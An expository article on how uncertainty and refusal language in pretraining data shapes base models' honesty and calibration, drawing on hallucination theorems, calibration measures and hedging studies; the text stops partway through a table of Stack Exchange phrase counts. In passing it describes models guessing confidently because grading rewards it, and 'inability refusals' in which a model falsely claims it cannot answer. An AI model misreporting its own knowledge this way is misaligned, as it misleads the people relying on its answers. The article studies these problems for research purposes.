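# How uncertainty and refusal language in pretraining data shapes the honesty of base models

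## What a base model learns and what honesty means for it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers build one in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, fits the network to a very large body of text, most of it from the web. A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants started as base models, and later training, known as post-training, gave them their manner of answering.

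The people who wrote the pretraining text often hedge, and they also admit that they don't know things and refuse requests. A base model learns these habits along with spelling, grammar and facts. Researchers have therefore asked whether the habits affect its honesty, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy and when it outputs "I don't know" or a refusal. The answer depends on what pretraining rewards and on what "honesty" could mean for a system that only predicts text.

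### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining the real next token is there in the document, and the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Averaging over a document of $T$ tokens gives the cross-entropy loss:

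$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model assigned it 0.01. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) traces the procedure through the code of nanoGPT, a small open implementation. The program shifts the text by one token to get the targets, computes the loss at every position in parallel, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss.

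The log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore write the same objective without mentioning tokens, as the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over documents $x$ from the training distribution. They treat a base model as an estimate of that distribution, and consider generating text one word at a time no more significant than people speaking one word at a time.

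The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a corpus holds many questions about the birthdays of obscure people, all alike as far as the model can tell, and that 30% of the replies are "I don't know" while the rest give a date. A model that puts probability 0.3 on "I don't know" has an average loss of 0.61 on the choice between the two kinds of reply. Lowering the probability to 0.05 raises the loss to 0.93, and raising it to 0.6 gives 0.79. So pretraining has no preference for or against admitted ignorance as such. What it rewards is getting the frequency right in each context. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays too, and in their illustration "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is a valid sentence, on a par with a correct date, while a made-up date is an error. (They also prove a lower bound on how often a calibrated base model will produce such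 errors.)

A base model's predictions depend on context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting how a web forum thread continues requires a model of the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. The same question may get an "I don't know" in one thread and a confident answer in another, and a good predictor reproduces both. The mix of sources in the training data also affects what the model learns. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of which came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A model trained on Dolma will therefore tend to reproduce the common habits of web writers.

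### From a base model to an assistant

A base model does not reliably answer a question and stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base as an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

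To get a usable answer from a base model, researchers write the prompt as the start of a document in which an answer comes next. The simplest version puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the line after it. Adding a few questions with their answers makes it a few-shot prompt, which also sets the length and tone of the reply. Marks and colleagues describe an early case from 2021, in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The network was still predicting text, but the prompt changed which text was likely. Any measurement of a base model's honesty therefore depends on the prompt. If every example gives a confident answer, "I don't know" becomes an unlikely continuation whatever the model has learned. It becomes more likely if one of the examples admits ignorance.

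Post-training makes the assistant's manner permanent. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests with good responses. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Any of these methods can change how confident the output sounds, which is why one studies base models to see what pretraining contributed.

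Even so, current base models learn from more than web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then used 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", in which they deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare for post-training, and finally 50 or 100 billion tokens chosen to extend the length of text the models can handle. Olmo 3 Base is released after all three stages, so a hedge in its output could come from a forum post or from an instruction example.

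### Honesty and truthfulness

Definitions of honesty for language models vary widely. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that some cover everything from accuracy to explainability. They settled on two requirements: a model must recognise what it does and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and convey that knowledge faithfully (self-expression). *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the distinction that matters most here, between honesty, which is stating what one believes, and truthfulness, which is stating what is objectively true.

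Accuracy and honesty can diverge in practice. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked assistants factual questions neutrally, treated the consistent answers as the models' beliefs, and then asked again with prompts that gave the models a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The models are now old, but the method of measuring accuracy and honesty separately is still sound.

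That benchmark counts a false statement as a lie only if it is meant to make someone believe it. Intent is hard to identify in a base model. If a prompt is the start of a swindler's letter, a good predictor will continue with the swindler's lies, and it would be odd to blame the model for them. Under a narrower and more useful definition, a base model is honest on plainly worded factual questions to the extent that the confidence its output expresses matches the probabilities it computes, and those probabilities match how often its answers are right.

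Suppose one model answers a hundred hard questions, prefaces each answer with "this is a guess", gives each a 0.2 probability of being correct, and gets twenty right. Another model gets sixty right but presents all hundred answers as certain. The second model is more truthful, with forty false answers compared with eighty, but the first is more honest.

### Calibration

The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Formally, if $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one, a model is calibrated when

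$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

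$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ten invented answers in two bins show the arithmetic.

| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.29$. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. This model is underconfident in its guesses and far too confident in the rest of its answers.

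The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten go in a single bin, the underconfidence cancels some of the overconfidence. Average confidence is then 0.63 and accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE drops to 0.13 although no answer has changed. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists this among the measure's best-known faults, and adds that a low ECE need not go with high accuracy. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. If the model had given each of the ten answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use those confidences to decide which answers to withhold. Li and colleagues treat the ability to make that decision separately, as selective prediction, and it matters at least as much as calibration for saying "I don't know" at the right moments.

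In a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure a base model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D, and they have often found base models well calibrated by this method. Confidence is harder to measure in free-form answers, because "4 July" and "July 4th" split the probability of one date between them. A common workaround is to sample many answers to the same question and see how often they agree.

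### Confidence in words

Readers mostly see a model's words, not its probabilities. Linguists use the term epistemic markers for words that signal how sure a speaker is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) divides them into weakeners, or hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". Linguistic calibration is how well the confidence expressed in words matches actual accuracy.

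An answer with no marker of certainty or uncertainty still conveys confidence. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty (a strengthener), and nearly as often when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed uncertainty (a weakener), they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. So when a base model answers in the flat style of an encyclopedia, readers take it to be nearly certain.

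Markers are a poor gauge of doubt, partly because their meaning is loose. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people took or used "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as politeness. Someone who is quite sure can still tell their manager, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." A model that learns from such sentences learns politeness together with uncertainty, and the loss doesn't require it to distinguish the two.

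### Three ways of declining

A model can also give no answer, and the reason matters. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstention, where the model lacks the basis for a reliable answer, from safety refusal, where it could comply but declines because the request is harmful. A model abstains if it answers "I don't know" when asked for the birthday of a village schoolteacher who left no records. It gives a safety refusal if it answers "I won't help with that" when asked how to make a nerve agent. Base models also produce inability refusals, which are worth treating as a separate kind. Here the model answers the nerve agent question with "Sorry, I don't understand the question", or claims not to know how. Usage varies, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts refusals over potential harm as abstention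 too.

Abstention is honest when the model's probability is spread across many possible answers. A safety refusal makes no claim about what the model knows, so it can't misreport that knowledge. An inability refusal is a claim that the model can't answer, which is false if it could have.

A base model can learn to produce admissions of ignorance, safety refusals, or replies like "I don't understand" without learning the others, because it learns how probable a reply is after a particular kind of text. Genealogy forums would supply many admissions of ignorance but hardly any safety refusals. Chatbot conversations that users posted online could supply the refusals, and help-desk logs could supply the "I don't understand" replies. Adding more of one kind doesn't change how often the others appear in their own contexts.

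It is less clear whether models learn knowledge-based and safety-based refusals separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two share a dominant pattern in a model's internal activations, and that features specific to each emerge mainly in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds only partial overlap between declining to answer because of ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. It is therefore plausible that learning one kind of refusal affects another. Lim and colleagues also found partial overlap, but the models they examined had all gone through instruction tuning, and base models may differ.

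### What would count as an answer

The influence of pretraining text on honesty depends on how often the text admits ignorance, in what style (a casual "no idea", a scientist's careful qualification, a polite formula), and in which situations. Style matters because it ties hedging to a kind of writer. Hedges will tend to accompany wrong answers if mostly careless writers hedge in a corpus, but may accompany right ones if mostly experts do. The situation is probably the hardest part, because a written "I don't know" reflects what its writer didn't know. A model trained on trillions of tokens may have learned the fact elsewhere, or may lack facts that every writer took for granted. More admissions of ignorance in the text will improve honesty only if they teach the model to admit ignorance when it lacks the knowledge itself.

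Researchers have four kinds of evidence. They can use theory to prove what a model that minimises the loss must do under stated assumptions about the corpus, such as the error-free training data that Kalai and colleagues assume for their bound, but not to measure how large an effect real text has. Counting phrases in corpora shows what was there to learn, but it doesn't distinguish a polite "might" from a doubtful one or show that a model learned anything from either. Tests of existing base models show how they behave, but these models differ in size, data and midtraining all at once, and most developers do not publish their data. To show that a change to the text caused a change in behaviour, researchers must train the same model with and without it.

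Experiments that vary the pretraining text are expensive. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Most research groups can't afford to repeat such a run for each variation in the text, so they train smaller models or continue training a finished one, and have to argue that the result would carry over to a full run.

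## What the training objective predicts about admitted ignorance

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text will produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if everything in the text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for one kind of fact. Their example is a post about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, when and why. People write many such posts, so a good predictor has to treat new ones as fairly likely. But one that a model makes up is almost certain to be false, because very few of the possible lunches took place.

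What someone ate for lunch is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule derives it from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the year *The Shining* came out (1977). Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model hallucinates arbitrary facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about half or more of the lunches in the model's output will be fictitious. Systematic facts, such as 17 < 252395, do follow from rules, and the proof gives no reason for a model to get them wrong.

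Their main proof covers neither questions nor "I don't know" responses. They mention ignorance only in a footnote, remarking that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions. Kalai and colleagues added both questions and admissions of ignorance to the theory in their 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the finished version, published in *Nature*.

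### From generating text to judging it

The newer proof compares generating valid text with recognising it. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$, which include "I don't know", and errors $\mathcal{E}$. It also assumes, in the model's favour, that the pretraining distribution $p$ contains no errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.

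Now set a test in which half the items come from $p$ and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The test-taker must label each item "valid" or "error". A language model can take this test without further training. One looks up the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that it assigns to the item and labels the item valid if that is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that get the wrong label (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then, for any model,

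$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the real data.

The proof treats false texts labeled valid separately from true texts labeled errors. A false text is labeled valid only if the model gave it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Because that text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

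Suppose true texts below the threshold carry 40% of the probability in the real data, which makes them 20% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 40% of its own probability below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they hold very little of it, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Nearly all of the 40% must therefore go to errors.

For a single birthday, the bound is very close to the true error rate. If a person never appears in the training data, the model can do no better than assign 1/365 to each date. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects them all, including the right one, and half of its labels are wrong. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Suppose instead that writers answer "I don't know" to such questions 30%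 of the time, and that the model matches them. The bound drops to $0.7 - 2/364$, about 69%, and the true error rate to 70%. Admissions of ignorance in the text therefore reduce errors, but only in proportion to how often writers make them.

All this depends on $\delta$ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect it. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the training loss at $s = 1$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not finished. The argument assumes only that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A small $\delta$ is a modest form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have $\delta = 0$ despite having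 learned nothing about the language.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues define an arbitrary-facts model to get a number for a whole class of facts. Each question $c$ appears with frequency $\mu(c)$, and its correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from the question's set of possible answers. Writers give the correct answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise reply "I don't know", so they never give a wrong answer.

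A question is a singleton if exactly one of the $N$ training examples answers it. Replies of "I don't know" don't count towards that one, so a question with one answer and ten admissions of ignorance is still a singleton. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N - \delta, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

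where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taken from the question that has the fewest. The term $\varepsilon_N$ allows for chance and shrinks as the data grow. The 2 is there because every question has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Alan Turing devised a way to use this rate to estimate the probability of seeing something new. If we remove one training example at random, the singleton rate is the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data. A user's next question is in roughly the same position as the removed example, so the rate estimates how often the model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data. The errors fall mainly on those unseen questions. Singletons did appear in the data, so a model with a good enough memory could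 get them right.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with birthdays, 20% of which appear only once. If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays each give a person's birthday that no other example gives, the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 0.005, because each person has 364 wrong dates, and the third is 0.015. Subtracting both terms from the singleton rate shows that a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner exists whose error rate is at most 20.1% here, so the bound cannot be much improved. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the theorem gives no positive minimum.

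The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples all concern the same million celebrities, then 20 million of the 21 million people, or 95%, have a birthday that appears only once, but the singleton rate is still 0.20. The prediction also assumes that users ask about each birthday in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

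Suppose we add 25 million examples to this corpus, each asking for the birthday of a different person not already in it and giving the reply "I don't know". They all count towards $N$, which rises to 125 million, but none is a singleton, so the singleton rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The 20 million one-off birthdays are still there. If the model can tell the new people from the old ones, it makes as many errors about the old ones as before, and its overall error rate is lower only because a fifth of the questions now call for "I don't know".

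### Why the model does not always decline

The training objective doesn't lead to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, because such a model predicts text badly, even though it would be easy to build and would never make an error. If writers admit ignorance in 10% of replies, a model that matches them has an average loss of 0.33 on the choice between declining and answering. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" has a loss of 4.15, because it gives only 1% probability to answering, which writers do in nine replies out of ten. It is also miscalibrated, with a $\delta$ of about 0.9, which is more than enough to cancel the bound. Kalai and colleagues mention a second model that avoids error, one that repeats a random training document word for word. It also predicts text badly, because it gives no probability to any new text.

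A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration only if it can decline to answer. When exactly one reply is valid, as in a multiple-choice exam with no "don't know" box, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without the $\delta$ term. They apply it to an old type of model that predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same predictions whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

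### Whose ignorance the model copies

The argument in the rest of this subsection is reasoning from the training objective, not a published theorem. It starts from the proof of the upper bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. The learner declines to answer with probability $1 - \alpha_c$, the same rate as the writers of its training data, whether or not it has memorised the answer. If the answer is missing from its data and it doesn't decline, it picks an answer at random.

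The training objective rewards a base model for predicting admissions of ignorance where writers would make them. These admissions reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's. Whether learning to predict them makes the model honest depends on where they appear in the corpus.

Two hypothetical corpora each contain a million questions about birthdays, with a reply to each. In both, 800,000 questions are about famous people, who each come up many times, and 200,000 are about obscure people, who each come up once. In both, 10% of the replies are "I don't know". In the even corpus, writers give that reply 10% of the time, regardless of who the question is about. In the concentrated corpus, they always answer questions about famous people and say "I don't know" to half of the questions about obscure people.

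We assume that a model trained on either corpus memorises the famous birthdays, distinguishes famous names from unfamiliar ones, and matches the frequency of "I don't know" in each group. We then imagine sampling its replies to new questions that keep the same proportions but name new obscure people.

After training on the even corpus, the model declines 10% of questions about famous people, although it has learned their birthdays, and answers the other 90% correctly. It also declines 10% of questions about obscure people, and answers the rest with a date that is wrong 364 times out of 365. After training on the concentrated corpus, it answers every question about famous people correctly. It declines half of the questions about obscure people and invents a date for the other half.

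A third corpus could produce a worse result. An obituary gives a date that its writer knows, and people who don't know the date have no reason to write an obituary. But many people admit on forums that they have forgotten a well-known fact. If all 100,000 admissions concern famous people, the model never declines to answer a question about an obscure person.

| Where the "I don't know" replies are | Right | "I don't know" although the model has the answer | "I don't know" when it doesn't | Wrong |
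|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 72% | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| On obscure people only | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| On famous people only | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

A phrase count would give 10% for all three corpora and for the output of all three models. But the singleton rates are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.20, in agreement with the last column. They differ because each "I don't know" about an obscure person replaces a one-off answer.

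The pattern is easy to write down in general. Let $u$ be 1 for a question whose answer the model lacks and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be the rate at which writers decline questions of that type. With bars for averages over all questions, and ignoring lucky guesses,

$$\text{wrong answers} = \bar{u}(1 - \bar{a}) - \text{Cov}(u, a),$$
$$\text{needless "I don't know"} = \bar{a}(1 - \bar{u}) - \text{Cov}(u, a).$$

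When writers decline mostly where the model lacks the answer, the covariance is positive and reduces wrong answers and needless admissions of ignorance by the same amount. Adding more admissions without changing where they fall only reduces wrong answers by increasing needless admissions. Raising the admission rate in the even corpus from 10% to 20% would cut wrong answers from 18% to 16% but increase needless admissions from 8% to 16%.

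A network could learn to use its own lack of knowledge as a cue if unfamiliar names produce a different internal pattern from familiar ones. In the concentrated corpus, that pattern would help predict "I don't know", so training would strengthen the connection between them. In the even corpus, it wouldn't help predict whether the writer will decline, so using it wouldn't lower the loss. The model might have a good internal signal of its ignorance in both cases but express it only after training on the concentrated corpus.

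The argument needs more than the theorem's small $\delta$. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* explains, calibration is always relative to some way of grouping statements. With one big group, even a constant prediction can be calibrated, and as the groups get finer, the model has to approach the true distribution everywhere. A model that declined 10% of all questions at random would match the concentrated corpus on average, but to do what the table shows, it must match that corpus separately for famous and obscure people. Matching each group lowers the loss, which is a reason to expect it where the difference is easy to detect. It is less certain for finer distinctions, such as between a fact the model saw three times and one it saw once. The learner in the supplement avoids this difficulty because the setup fixes the writers' rate for each question.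 A real model has to infer that rate from the wording of the question and from its other training.

The results also depend on how a reply is chosen from the model's distribution. The replies in the table are random samples. If the single most probable reply were chosen instead, the model trained on the even corpus would decline every question about an obscure person, since "I don't know" has a probability of 10% and each date has only 0.25%. But models generate replies token by token. If answers in the corpus begin with "Her birthday is", then "Her" has a 90% probability of being the first word, and only a date can follow those three words. Kalai and Vempala's footnote about missing retractions applies here. Writers who start that sentence know the date, so the corpus has no examples from which the model could learn to stop halfway and admit that it doesn't.

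Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that, according to their analysis, most hallucinations would not disappear if developers removed errors from the corpus and included abstentions. Their bound applies however many abstentions there are, but it doesn't rule out that abstentions in the right places would help. If every question that would have been a singleton were answered only with "I don't know", the singleton rate would be zero and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. This would require deleting every fact that appears only once, and ordinary web text isn't written with a model's gaps in mind. Some researchers have instead written synthetic corpora that express uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge.

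### Objections to the theory

One technical criticism concerns a bound in the 2024 paper whose error term grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound is vacuous for a large enough corpus unless all unseen facts are also assumed to be equally probable on average. Kalai and Vempala had noted this restriction, and they prove a stronger bound under the extra assumption. Even the stronger bound is of little use for birthdays. At 99% confidence it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which is 300/364, or 0.82, so at a singleton rate of 0.20 the bound would be negative and imply nothing. The arbitrary-facts theorem subtracts only 2/364, because it assumes that every option is equally likely to be the correct answer. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of lunches. As Kalai and Vempala observe, some people eat the same thing every day,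 and a model that learned their habits would hallucinate less.

*Innovation* also separates two easily confused claims. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, which follows whenever the probability of unseen facts exceeds the error term. The second, which the birthday example relies on, is that the model hallucinates at a rate close to that probability.

Kalai and colleagues reject the reading of the theory as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and output "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in their sense. The result therefore concerns base models, and later training can remove the errors, though the model loses calibration. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that it may be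 easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with limited ability has to work out how confident to be.

The lower bound assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions have the same distribution as the text. These assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping them would raise the error rate, so the bound is still informative. Their argument is convincing for falsehoods, which models are known to repeat, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in general. Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might lower the minimum rate, for example because each document contains several facts. Experiments by Miao and Kearns, which Kalai and colleagues cite, largely confirm the predicted relation between hallucination,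 singletons and calibration.

A low singleton rate doesn't mean that a model is accurate. Articles and books usually appear many times on the web, in CVs, indexes and reference lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, which fail to store what a simple database would hold. A model can therefore lack a fact that is common in the corpus, and writers' admissions of ignorance don't indicate where such gaps are.

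The theory's most serious limitation is that it classes every reply as correct, wrong or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question back. In their framework, "I think it's 7 March, but I'm guessing" is an error if the date is wrong, just as "7 March" would be. By the definition of honesty for base models given earlier, the hedged reply could be honest. The copying argument also applies to hedges, because a model learns how often people write "I think" before each type of claim. However, the singleton bound doesn't cover hedges, and none of these theorems predicts how well a base model's hedges will track its accuracy.

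### Why guessing survives later training

Even if post-training can teach a model to decline at the right moments, assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure scores better on average by guessing than by declining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

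They show the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini, but o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

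Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. That is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They tested the idea on four assistants available in early 2026, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using a simple method for reducing hallucination in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced wrong answers but also cut accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9,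 so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing and would penalize at least one useful fix. It is weaker evidence that grading makes today's assistants guess, because the experiment didn't train any model under a different grading rule. Kalai and colleagues also concede, in favor of ordinary grading, that real users seldom say how sure they want an answer to be.

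## How often web text hedges, and who does the hedging

According to the argument from the training objective, a base model learns to admit ignorance where the writers of its training text did, and it should learn to hedge where they hedged. Researchers can partly learn where writers hedge by counting phrases in corpora. The most informative count so far came from an attempt to explain an odd experimental result.

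### Confident openings and wrong answers

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, put epistemic markers into trivia prompts. After a question such as "What is the capital of France?" they added the start of a reply, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let the model continue. They wrote 50 of these openings and tried each one on the same questions: 200 from TriviaQA, 200 from Natural Questions (Google queries), 200 from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and 53 about capital cities. They kept only questions with one-word answers, which favoured common answers that a model was likely to get right. A reply counted as right if the answer appeared within ten tokens.

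The main model was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3 and a base model. It answered less accurately after confident openings than after uncertain ones. Averaged over the four sets, it was right 47% of the time after a weakener (a phrase expressing doubt) and 40% after a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty). On TriviaQA it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". If a base model continues text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing, a confident opening ought to have led to better answers, because it suggests a knowledgeable writer.

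Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five other OpenAI models. Accuracy was higher with weakeners in all of them except Ada, the smallest, which got fewer than one answer in ten right either way. For GPT-4, which had been through post-training, the gap narrowed to three points (82% against 79%). These models are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current ones from the size of the effect.

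Most of the gap comes from strengtheners with factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. The researchers classed 11 of the 18 strengtheners as factive. Davinci's accuracy was 35% after factive openings and 47% after the others. It was lowest after "We realize it's", where the model named only 14% of the capitals, although it had the facts, since it named every capital after many other openings. One possible reason is that "We realize it's" usually leads to something like "a long way to travel" and seldom to the name of a city, in which case the model was mostly going off the subject rather than naming the wrong city.

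The weakeners were a mixed group too, and included "Wikipedia says it's" and seven other openings that mention Wikipedia or the internet, because a writer who cites a source takes less responsibility for the claim. These openings were among the best performers. "Online says it's" reached 66% on TriviaQA, ahead of the 63% that davinci scored with no marker. The seven-point difference between weakeners and strengtheners therefore reflects the kind of phrase as well as the confidence it expresses.

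The rarity of an opening had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), so unusual wording alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Weakeners also didn't make davinci more confident in the right answer. When it answered a TriviaQA question correctly, it gave the answer an average probability of 53% after a weakener and 55% after a strengthener, and after weakeners it spread the remaining probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives. These differences are small, but they fit the meanings of the words. Davinci had apparently learned something of what hedges mean, even though it answered more accurately after them.

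### Askers and answerers on Stack Exchange

To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues counted five phrases of uncertainty and seven of certainty in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a widely used open pretraining corpus. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where questions and answers are separate posts, and they counted the phrases in each type of post. The table gives occurrences per million words. It leaves out "evidently it's", which hardly ever occurs, and combines "I'm" with "I am".

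| Phrase | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
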